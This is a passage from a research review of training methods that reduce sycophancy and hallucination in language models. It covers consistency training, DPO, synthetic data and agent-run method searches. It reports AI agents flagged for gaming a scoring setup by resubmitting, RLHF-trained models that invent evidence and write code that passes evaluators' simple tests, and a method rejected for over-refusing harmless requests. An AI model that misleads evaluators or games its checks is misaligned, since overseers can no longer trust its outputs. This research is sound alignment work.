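The endorsement rates in the first two rows exclude replies that take no explicit side, which were the majority before training. On statements of harmful intent, Qwen3 8B's endorsement rate fell from 52% to 3%, but only 16% of its replies took a side before training, compared with 86% after. As a share of all replies, explicit endorsement fell from about 8% to 2%, while explicit criticism rose from about 7% to 83%. Most of the improvement came from replies that shifted from taking no side to criticising the user. On general advice, Qwen3 both endorsed and criticised users more often after training.

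A user with a harmful plan arguably needs the model to take a side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral, and it still accepted such users' framing and comforted them. When a user said they had cheated on their girlfriend, the model replied that their feelings were valid. A penalty that detects only explicit agreement would not apply to that reply.

The method has drawbacks. The trained model blamed more forum posters whom the community had cleared than the other methods did, although its verdicts were more accurate overall. Some trained models also began to reply as a character in the story, describing how hurt they felt. Qwen3 did this in 27% of its replies to statements of harmful intent, and an extra round of training reduced the rate to 5%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no loss on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. They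 did not test whether people find the advice more useful.

The simulated vetoes also give only the direction of the correction, so developers still need data on how people respond to decide when to stop. In the runs on general advice, Qwen3's endorsement rate was 83% after one round of training, 70% after two and 45% after three, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that further rounds would lower it more. The human rate was a little over 50%. The researchers had tuned the settings on other questions from the same set to bring the model close to the human rate, and then used those settings throughout.

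They also trained a separate model for each dataset. The model that almost never endorses harmful plans learned only from prompts describing such plans, and nobody tested it on users who had done nothing wrong. An assistant has to deal with both kinds of user, so the next experiment should train one model on a mixture and report how often it criticises each kind.

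## Retraining on examples in which the model disagrees with the user

Penalizing agreement requires a detector to check every answer the model produces during training. Developers can avoid the need for a detector by retraining the model on examples whose correct answers they already know, including many in which the user is wrong. They can generate thousands of these examples from templates and add them before preference training, when many models are already sycophantic. The model may instead learn a simpler rule than the intended one, such as contradicting users or ignoring whatever they suggest.

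### Opinions unrelated to the truth

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned items from 17 public datasets, for tasks such as labelling the sentiment of a film review, into true or false claims. They paired each claim with a user who had a random name, age and university and who agreed or disagreed with it at random. In one example, Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford, disagrees with the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. He asks whether the model agrees with the claim, and the training answer is "Agree".

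Because the user's opinion is random, it is right about half the time. Always agreeing or always disagreeing with it would not fit the data, so the model does best by ignoring the opinion and judging the claim.

A model can learn to judge a claim independently of the user's opinion only if it can already classify the claim correctly as true or false. Otherwise, it can't predict the training answers and may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. Wei and colleagues took 100,000 examples, removed the opinions, tested each model on the claims, and discarded every example that the model got wrong.

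This filter works less well on a model that has learned few of the facts, because a guess between two options is right half the time. If a model has learned whether 90% of the claims are true and guesses on the rest, about 95% of the examples that pass the filter are ones it has learned. If it has learned only 20%, the figure is 33%, and most of its training data is still effectively random to it.

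Wei and colleagues retrained four Flan-PaLM models, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions, for 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts this data to one part ordinary instruction data. They tested the models on the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues and on 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before retraining, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum when the user gave no opinion, but all four tended to accept the sums when a professor of mathematics endorsed them.

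| Model | Change in siding with users' opinions | Response to absurd sums the user endorses, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | −8.8 points | Always agrees |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | −4.7 points | Rejects nearly all |
| Flan-cont-PaLM 62B (longer pretraining) | −10.0 points | Rejects nearly all |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | between −4.7 and −8.8 points | Rejects nearly all |

Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest model failed because it had passed the filter mostly by guessing, and its failure is consistent with that. The filter mattered for larger models too. The 62B model responded erratically to the sums without the filter but was almost always right with it.

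Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 points. Another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning changed them by between −3.6 and +0.7, so the sycophancy data did not visibly harm these skills. When training on the sycophancy data continued beyond 1,000 steps, the models gradually began to side with users' opinions more often again.

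Every sum in the test is false, so a model that disagreed with everything would get full marks. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but the models could not reliably recognise them as true even when no user gave an opinion. How often the models sided with users on the opinion questions changed only slightly, which is some reassurance because a model that always contradicted users would never have sided with them. Nobody tested directly whether the retrained models still agreed with users who were right.

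### Preference pairs with right and wrong suggestions

The same idea works with preference pairs, where the sycophantic answer becomes the rejected one. *Mitigating Sycophancy in Large Language Models via Direct Preference Optimization* (Khan, Alam and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train models on 1,000 prompts, each with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer. It reports that sycophancy fell by an average of 85% on persona-based tests and 84% on preference-driven ones. Developers can't count on a reduction that large, because in later experiments DPO's effect ranged from a large improvement to a clear deterioration, depending on the model.

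Chen, Huang and Chen (2025) argue in *Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs* that a model should assess a user's suggestion rather than ignore it. The user suggests the right answer in half of the 1,000 preference pairs and a wrong one in the rest. The chosen answer is always correct, and the rejected answer is the user's suggestion if that is wrong, or a different option if the user is right.

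They also had models write such data as multiple-choice questions on ten topics, with a user's suggestion included. The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B after training on different data. The figures show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the user's remark was added to the plain question.

| Training | User suggests the right answer | User suggests a wrong answer | User rejects the right answer |
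|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, curated examples | +28.6 | −6.6 | +10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, curated pairs | +16.0 | −5.6 | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs written by Llama itself | +11.6 | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs written by a Mistral model | +11.4 | −1.1 | −3.0 |

Wrong suggestions did almost no harm after training on the model's own data, which is encouraging because that data is so easy to produce. Chen, Huang and Chen treat numbers close to zero as a sign of low sycophancy and so rank SFT last. That ranking fits poorly with their aim of teaching the model to accept good suggestions, since SFT gained most from them. SFT also gained 10 points when the user *rejected* the right answer. Deference can't explain that gain, but the user's remark names the right answer, so a model that did not know it can take it from the remark.

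A model's accuracy after a user suggests an answer depends both on how much it defers to the user and on how it ordinarily uses new information. Testing only questions that the model already answers correctly on its own would remove most of the second effect.

The researchers also added the curated pairs to the ordinary preference training of four other models. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion hardly changed, and most of the models abandoned right answers less often when asked "Are you sure?". In a separate test on Llama, 100 to 250 pairs sometimes worked better than all 1,000.

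### Training the model to answer as if the hint were absent

Like Mohsin's reward, consistency training needs no answer key, because it takes its target from what the model says without a user's opinion. The developer asks a question *x* without a hint and keeps the model's answer *y*. They then add a user's opinion to make a new prompt *x′*, and train the model to give the same answer by minimising

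$$-\log \pi(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x),$$

where π₀ is the model before this training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method, which Chua and colleagues had devised, on five Google models.

They also introduced a version that works on the model's activations. In a preliminary experiment, they recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on the question without the hint and copied them into the model as it processed the question with the hint. This raised the share of questions on which it resisted the hint from 49% to 86%. Their training method teaches the model to produce similar activations without the copying. It penalises the squared difference between the activations on the two prompts, over the final stretch of text that both prompts share.

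They compared both versions with DPO, using the model's answer to the plain question as the chosen answer and its answer to the hinted question as the rejected one. They also compared them with SFT on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's suggested wrong answer on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before | SFT on old answers | DPO | Consistency of answers | Consistency of activations |
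|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Consistency training on answers helped all five models. DPO was the best method for the smallest model, but it nearly doubled the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed wrong suggestions, from 14% to 27%. Irpan and colleagues do not explain the increase. Perhaps Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so the chosen and rejected answers in many pairs picked the same option and differed only in details unrelated to sycophancy.

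The source of the answers also mattered. Accuracy on plain MMLU questions stayed within 2.5 points of its original level under both kinds of consistency training, but SFT on the old answers lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports competitive results on sycophancy from matching activations in other parts of the network.

In Irpan's training data, the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model could therefore fit the data by ignoring the user's preference, as intended, or by avoiding whichever option the user prefers. The sycophancy test also contains only wrong suggestions, so it cannot distinguish these two behaviors.

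A more basic objection is that the training preserves any faults the model has without the hint. This objection also applies to Mohsin's reward. For example, a model that overpraises weak poems no matter who wrote them would learn to keep overpraising them.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found evidence of this kind of problem. They applied seven consistency methods to 108 "model organisms", which are open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters deliberately trained to have a fault. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that develops from training on a narrow bad task), but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training suppresses faults that vary between prompts or samples and strengthens those that are stable. The conference version, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral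 to Alignment*, presents evidence that generating labels shifts the distribution of training answers, which may cause the effect.

The two results are compatible because Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model behaved well without the hint, whereas Africa and Mani started with models that had artificial faults, which others would have tried to repair first. Africa and Mani acknowledge that it is unclear how well these faults represent those of deployed models. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards. Consistency training is therefore more useful for extending good behaviour to new prompts than for correcting a model that flatters everyone.

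### AI agents that search for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for better training methods. They chose ten faults, three of which are relevant here, and for each fault a small open model with room to improve.

| Fault | Model | Tests the agents tried to improve | Test hidden from the agents |
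|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | Questions with a user's suggestion, feedback on users' work, forum disputes | Conversations in which the user persists with a false assumption |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.2 3B | Claims that a supplied source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | OLMo 3 7B | Stated confidence, unanswerable questions | Uncertainty about science questions |

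Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, then received the scores and tried again. The rules banned benchmark data and answers copied from a stronger model. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, mostly for repeat submissions in the hope of a lucky score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

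For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve, so it was hard to succeed by specialising. When the researchers had agents work on a single test of another fault, prompt injection, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it widened the gap by 12% on a second test and closed only 2% of it on a third.

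To reduce sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on Wei's approach. To stop the model from concealing uncertainty, the agents started with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference methods such as DPO when these scored better.

For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The researchers then applied the leading method with the best hidden-test result to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gain persisted. They also ran audits of one, three and five turns, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new situations to provoke the fault and scored the worst behaviour in each conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

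The hallucination result concerns faithfulness to a source. It is not evidence that the trained model states fewer false facts from memory, which is the aim of preference pairs with factuality labels.

Methods that scored higher on the benchmarks did not always do better in the audits. In one extra run on sycophancy, the agents could train only methods that a judge considered novel. The winning method beat the winner without this restriction on the benchmarks, but in the audits it did worse than that winner and barely better than the untrained model. On deception, where lower audit scores are better, the winner scored 5.7, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the untrained model 7.5.

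Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 experienced researchers for training ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers chose to work on. The humans had one attempt each, without feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tries. The comparison therefore shows the value of running many experiments more than it shows that the agents had better ideas.

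### Whether the data or the objective mattered more

In an appendix, Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the sycophancy search with limits on what the agents could change. Two runs allowed only SFT, and a third also allowed self-distillation with a KL term. In the most relevant form of self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model gets the prompt without the user's pressure. The model in training gets the prompt with the pressure and learns to match the copy's probabilities for every possible next token. SFT would give it only one sampled answer to imitate.

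| What the agents could use | Best overall score | Gap closed on feedback | Gap closed on forum disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT, any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT and KL self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Letting the agents build new data made no visible difference as long as they had to use SFT. Adding the KL term roughly quadrupled the score. In the unrestricted run, most methods also used activation steering, which pushes the model's activations in a direction chosen to reduce sycophancy. The winning method used steering to build a less sycophantic teacher and trained the model to match it.

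Chen, Wen and Kirchner's conclusion that the objective matters more than the data is too strong as a general rule. No run combined the KL term with public data alone, so the improvement may have required both the new objective and pairs of prompts with and without pressure. The steered teacher also makes the effects of the objective and the data harder to separate, because it changes the answers the model learns from. The researchers ran each condition once, on one small model, and did not use the hidden test or the audits.

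The eight-point difference between the last two rows could be noise, because when the team repeated runs in a related experiment, the results varied by more than the gaps between its conditions, which were as large as 12 points. The 14-point gain from adding the KL term is somewhat more convincing.

SFT closed about 40% of the gap on the feedback test, which checks whether a model gives kinder reviews of work the user likes. Its low overall score comes from the other tests. Irpan's consistency training, which also uses SFT, closed a quarter of the gap on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2 2B. Simple retraining can reduce one kind of sycophancy while leaving others almost unchanged.

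Even the unrestricted winner made little progress on the most familiar kind of sycophancy, in which the user suggests an answer. Its geometric mean of 26.4% over three tests implies that it closed only about 8% of the gap to a perfect score on these questions, although a model with 2 billion parameters may not be able to reach a perfect score.

### Retraining a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some supervised training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, acted as the researcher. It could propose only training data, and it had to address ten faults together without making any of them significantly worse.

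In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. By contrast, Meta used more than 1.4 million human preference comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

This suggests that a small, well-chosen dataset can substantially reduce faults that the developer can already measure. However, the score combines all ten faults, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy alone changed. The agent also chose its data by repeatedly running the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which biases that score in favour of its best attempt. The improvement has not been tested under extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Anthropic's full training has to achieve much more than a good score on these ten faults.

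### What the capability checks missed

The agents' methods for the small models had to pass checks on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (precise instructions). A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 IFEval prompts and a score near 60%, each interval extends about seven points either way, so a method could pass even if the model's score fell by 13 points.

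All ten reported methods lowered the IFEval score. On hallucination and four other faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop is within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance alone. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods and GSM8K scores for seven, so the main measured harm was to instruction-following. A plausible reason is that a model trained to disregard a user's pressure may also disregard some of the user's instructions.

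None of these benchmarks measures whether people find the answers useful, clear or suitably kind. In the searches on larger models, the researchers added a check for refusing harmless requests, which gives some indication of whether a method makes answers worse in these other ways. On GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method failed that check. The table compares it with the best method that passed.

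| Fault | Gap closed by the best method that passed | Gap closed by the method rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy or encouraging delusions | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |

The rejected method reduced sycophancy almost four times as much, but the model refused harmless requests more often. If nobody had measured those refusals, the rejected method would have looked much better than the other one. The comparison does not show that reducing sycophancy requires more refusals, because both methods also targeted faults such as helping with harmful plans, where refusing is often correct.

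A check for refusals would still miss a model that answers every question but needlessly disputes what the user says. To guard against this, the agents' best method for deception included training prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other the corresponding true one. The model was trained to correct the false statement and affirm the true one. For example, it should object when the user calls Sydney the capital of Australia, but carry on when the user names Canberra.

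The same design would test any method in this section well. A developer could take questions that the model answers correctly on its own, have the user endorse the right answer, and count how often the model then gives a different one.

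## Preference pairs labelled for factual accuracy

Training on preference pairs can also reduce hallucination if the chosen answer in each pair is the more accurate one. Ordinary labels don't ensure this, because checking a fact takes a labeller much longer than noticing that an answer reads well. Since 2023, researchers have used automatic fact-checkers to choose the better answer or to correct people's choices. The trained models usually make fewer errors, but some also give fewer correct facts. The improvement can also look much larger when the same tool is used to label the data and score the results.

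### Why ordinary labels miss fabrication

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 answers and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make five models answer in different styles. Crowd workers again marked the errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

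| Style | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. The researchers' figures rest on roughly 60 answers per style, so the differences between styles are uncertain, but the crowd workers missed many errors in every style. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Since people also gave assertive answers higher quality scores (the correlation was 0.68), a reward model trained on their choices would probably learn to reward confidence.

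In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show what can happen when a model is trained against such a reward. They used online RL to train Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The reward model had been trained either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's judgements of similar arguments. They also trained a coding model of the same size to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

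Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns cover problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
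| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the models' output, although its accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

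Three minutes is very little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and people given longer might have caught more errors. But Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which is good evidence that the reward caused the problem and that more accurate labels could help.

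### Letting a fact-checker choose the better answer

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced the human labeller with an automatic procedure. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people from Llama 1 7B and scored each biography with FActScore, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a smaller model to check them against Wikipedia. In every pair of biographies of the same person, they labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This could produce up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total. They then fine-tuned the model on all the sampled biographies and applied DPO to the pairs.

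Suppose the model writes these two biographies of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, who had three children and died in London in 1852:

- **A:** "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. Her father was Lord Byron. She died in 1860."
- **B:** "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. Her father was Lord Byron. She studied with Augustus De Morgan, translated an article on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine and added notes of her own. She had five children and died in Paris in 1860."

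When answers are scored by the percentage of their claims that are true, biography A, with three true claims out of four, scores 75%, and biography B, with six out of nine, scores 67%. A becomes the chosen answer although B contains twice as many correct facts. DPO then lowers the probability of everything in B relative to A, including B's true claims.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "In what year did Ada Lovelace die?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 12 of the 20 answers were 1852, the claim that she died in 1852 would score 0.6. The false claim that she died in 1860 would also score 0.6, because the score doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the most common answer. It measures only how consistently the model answers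 the question, so a misconception that the model repeated every time would score 1.

They did the same for questions about medical conditions. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on people and conditions absent from the training data. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that were false.

| Model | Biographies: correct facts | False facts | Hallucination rate | Medicine: correct facts | False facts | Hallucination rate |
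|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 36.4% |
| DPO, Wikipedia labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 21.7% |
| DPO, confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 29.6% |

Training on the Wikipedia labels produced biographies with 61% fewer false facts than SFT alone, and more correct ones. The hallucination rate was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's, but the biographies contained 10% fewer correct facts. Training on the confidence labels was less reliable, and on Llama 1 it slightly increased the number of false medical facts.

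Training on these pairs will probably help less if the model is already a finished assistant. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on the Wikipedia-labelled pairs, false facts per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1 with no loss of correct ones, but false medical facts fell only from 5.5 to 5.3.

FActScore produced both the labels and these results, so the researchers checked the results by having people count the errors in Llama 1's answers. By their count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medicine, so the improvement was real. Nobody tested the effect on other requests. GPT-4 rated the trained Llama 2 model's answers as less conversational about two times in three, and some biographies listed facts out of chronological order.

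### Training on facts the model does not know

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies, using chosen answers from a model that could look things up. The trained model made more factual errors.

| Training | Source of the chosen or example answers | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| SFT | The model's own answers | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
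| SFT | The model with retrieved documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO | The model's own answers, picked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO | The model with retrieved documents | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The answers written with documents were much more accurate, at 55.4%, but training on them with DPO produced the least accurate model. Lin and colleagues explain that these answers contain facts the model never learned, so training on them encourages it to hallucinate.

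Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this explanation in a more controlled way. They sorted trivia questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer them, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. A simple equation fitted the results well:

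$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. With a half-and-half mixture, learning all the known facts raises accuracy to 40.6%, and learning all the unknown ones as well lowers it to 36.4%.

The model learned unknown facts slowly, so the harm mostly came late in training. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on test questions that the original model had answered reliably, so the training had damaged the model's use of facts it already knew. A possible reason, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that after a model learns a new fact,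 it becomes more likely to give that fact's answer in unrelated contexts.

Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage. Training only on facts that the model sometimes got right gave the highest accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. A third remedy was to change the answers to unknown questions to "I don't know". With a half-and-half mixture, this reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all test questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to 36%.

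Gekhman and colleagues studied SFT on short questions with one model, and left DPO to later work. Others have proposed conservative reward models for unfamiliar facts. Unknown facts are probably only part of the explanation in Lin's experiment, because SFT on the retrieved answers did little harm compared with DPO on the same answers. As Blank and colleagues showed for sycophancy, DPO rewards whatever is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. A writer with documents gives more specific details, and a model without documents can imitate this only by making details up.

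A later experiment fits this explanation. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training, its answers to the test questions contained 877 correct sentences, up from 461, and 1,347 false ones, up from 476. The model had learned to write longer answers without learning enough facts to fill them. Chosen and rejected answers should therefore come from the same model under the same conditions.

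### Separating factual requests from the rest

Lin and colleagues applied this lesson to a general assistant, Llama 2 70B. They first had the model separate requests that call for accuracy, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

The SFT stage used the pretrained model's own answers for requests that needed facts and human-written answers for the rest. The preference stage used two sets of pairs. In the first, the model judged which of its answers followed the instructions better. For the second, which covered only factual requests, a fact-checker with access to documents scored four answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The researchers dropped a pair if its two answers differed much in how well they followed instructions, so that training for accuracy would not make the answers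 less useful.

| SFT examples | Preference pairs | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Hallucination rate (share of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Instruction-following | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 57.7% |
| Human-written | Factuality only | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 52.9% |
| Mixed sources | Instruction-following | 50.4% | 24.0 | 28.7 | 53.7% |
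| Mixed sources (FLAME) | Both | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 52.1% |

The first row is the baseline for the win rates. FLAME cut false facts by 19% relative to this baseline without losing correct facts or instruction-following ability. Training only on factuality pairs cut false facts further, but the judge preferred the baseline's answers about 59% of the time.

Most of FLAME's gain on biographies came from changing the SFT examples, but on two broader sets of factual requests, about two thirds of the gain came from adding the factuality pairs. Classifying requests as factual or not also helped. In a version with ordinary SFT, building factuality pairs from every request instead of only the factual ones lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. More than half the claims in FLAME's biographies were still false, so the method improved a weak model somewhat but did not make it reliable.

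### Labelling sentences and correcting existing pairs

A whole-answer label applies equally to every sentence in the answer. Gu and colleagues instead used a specialised model, ANAH-v2, to label each sentence. DPO's implied reward *h(y)* is a sum over sentences, so they could keep only the terms for the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the false sentences of the rejected one. In the Lovelace example, training would no longer raise the probability of A's false date or lower that of B's true sentence about Babbage.

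They trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers to about 8,000 questions. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 judged correct rose from 49% to 78%, while DPO without the masking reached 68%. Covering more topics helped. With the same amount of data, training on one question from each of 2,682 topics gave 69%, while three questions from each of 894 topics gave 65%.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) corrected an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. When the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, the researchers swapped them. They also added false versions of correct answers, for a total of 45,000 pairs.

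Their method, F-DPO, also changes the objective. For a pair with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \beta\lambda\big),$$

with λ set to 100. If β is 0.1, the extra term is 10. Under plain DPO, a pair has almost no further effect once the implied rewards differ by 5. With the extra term, training continues to push the two answers apart at nearly full strength at that point, and the push halves only when the difference reaches 10.

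Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the hallucination rate as the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Ordinary DPO raised this rate in five models. F-DPO lowered it in six, and the average across all seven fell from 22% before training to 12%. The newest model, Qwen3 8B from 2025, improved most, from 42% to 8%. The researchers also tested the two changes separately on five of the models.

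| Training | Average hallucination rate, five models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 20.0% |
| Swapped labels only | 16.3% |
| Extra term only | 13.1% |
| Both (F-DPO) | 7.9% |

This comparison probably doesn't separate the effect of changing the data from the effect of changing the objective. If a pair whose chosen answer is false isn't swapped, the formula as written reverses the sign of the extra term, and the pair then has almost no effect on training. The extra term alone would therefore also remove most of the influence of bad preference labels. Both changes rely on the same factuality labels, so the safest conclusion is that those labels helped.

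### Mistakes by the fact-checker

Gu's and Chaduvula's results are less impressive when scored with something other than the labelling tool. When Gu and colleagues scored their model with FActScore on the same questions, accuracy rose from 19% to 26%, a gain of 6 points compared with 28 by ANAH-v2. The advantage of masking over plain DPO shrank from 9 points to 2.

In Chaduvula's study, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and judged the answers. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from outside the training dataset, its judgements gave an average hallucination rate of 3.5% before training, 4.5% after ordinary DPO and 3.1% after F-DPO. F-DPO's large gain almost disappeared on these prompts, although the low initial rate left little room for improvement. The best independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with fixed answers about common misconceptions. Qwen2.5 14B chose the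 right answer 50% of the time before training, 47% after ordinary DPO and 59% after F-DPO.

GPT-4o-mini also applied a very broad definition of factual error. Under the labelling instructions, vague or incomplete answers counted as hallucinated. In one test, it gave a factuality score of 9 to an answer that refused to help break encryption and 1 to an answer that went along with the request, on the grounds that this was illegal and unethical. The labels therefore partly measured completeness, and the scores partly measured safety. This may be why F-DPO raised helpfulness scores in all seven models on the researchers' own test set but hardly changed them on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3 8B's score fell slightly.

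Random labelling mistakes do limited harm, but systematic ones are worse. If a fact-checker picks the wrong answer at random in one pair in ten, the learned reward still favours the accurate answer by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A checker that passes any claim too vague to verify will consistently favour vague answers, and DPO will teach the model to be vague. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several metrics to label summaries, which should help if the metrics make different mistakes.

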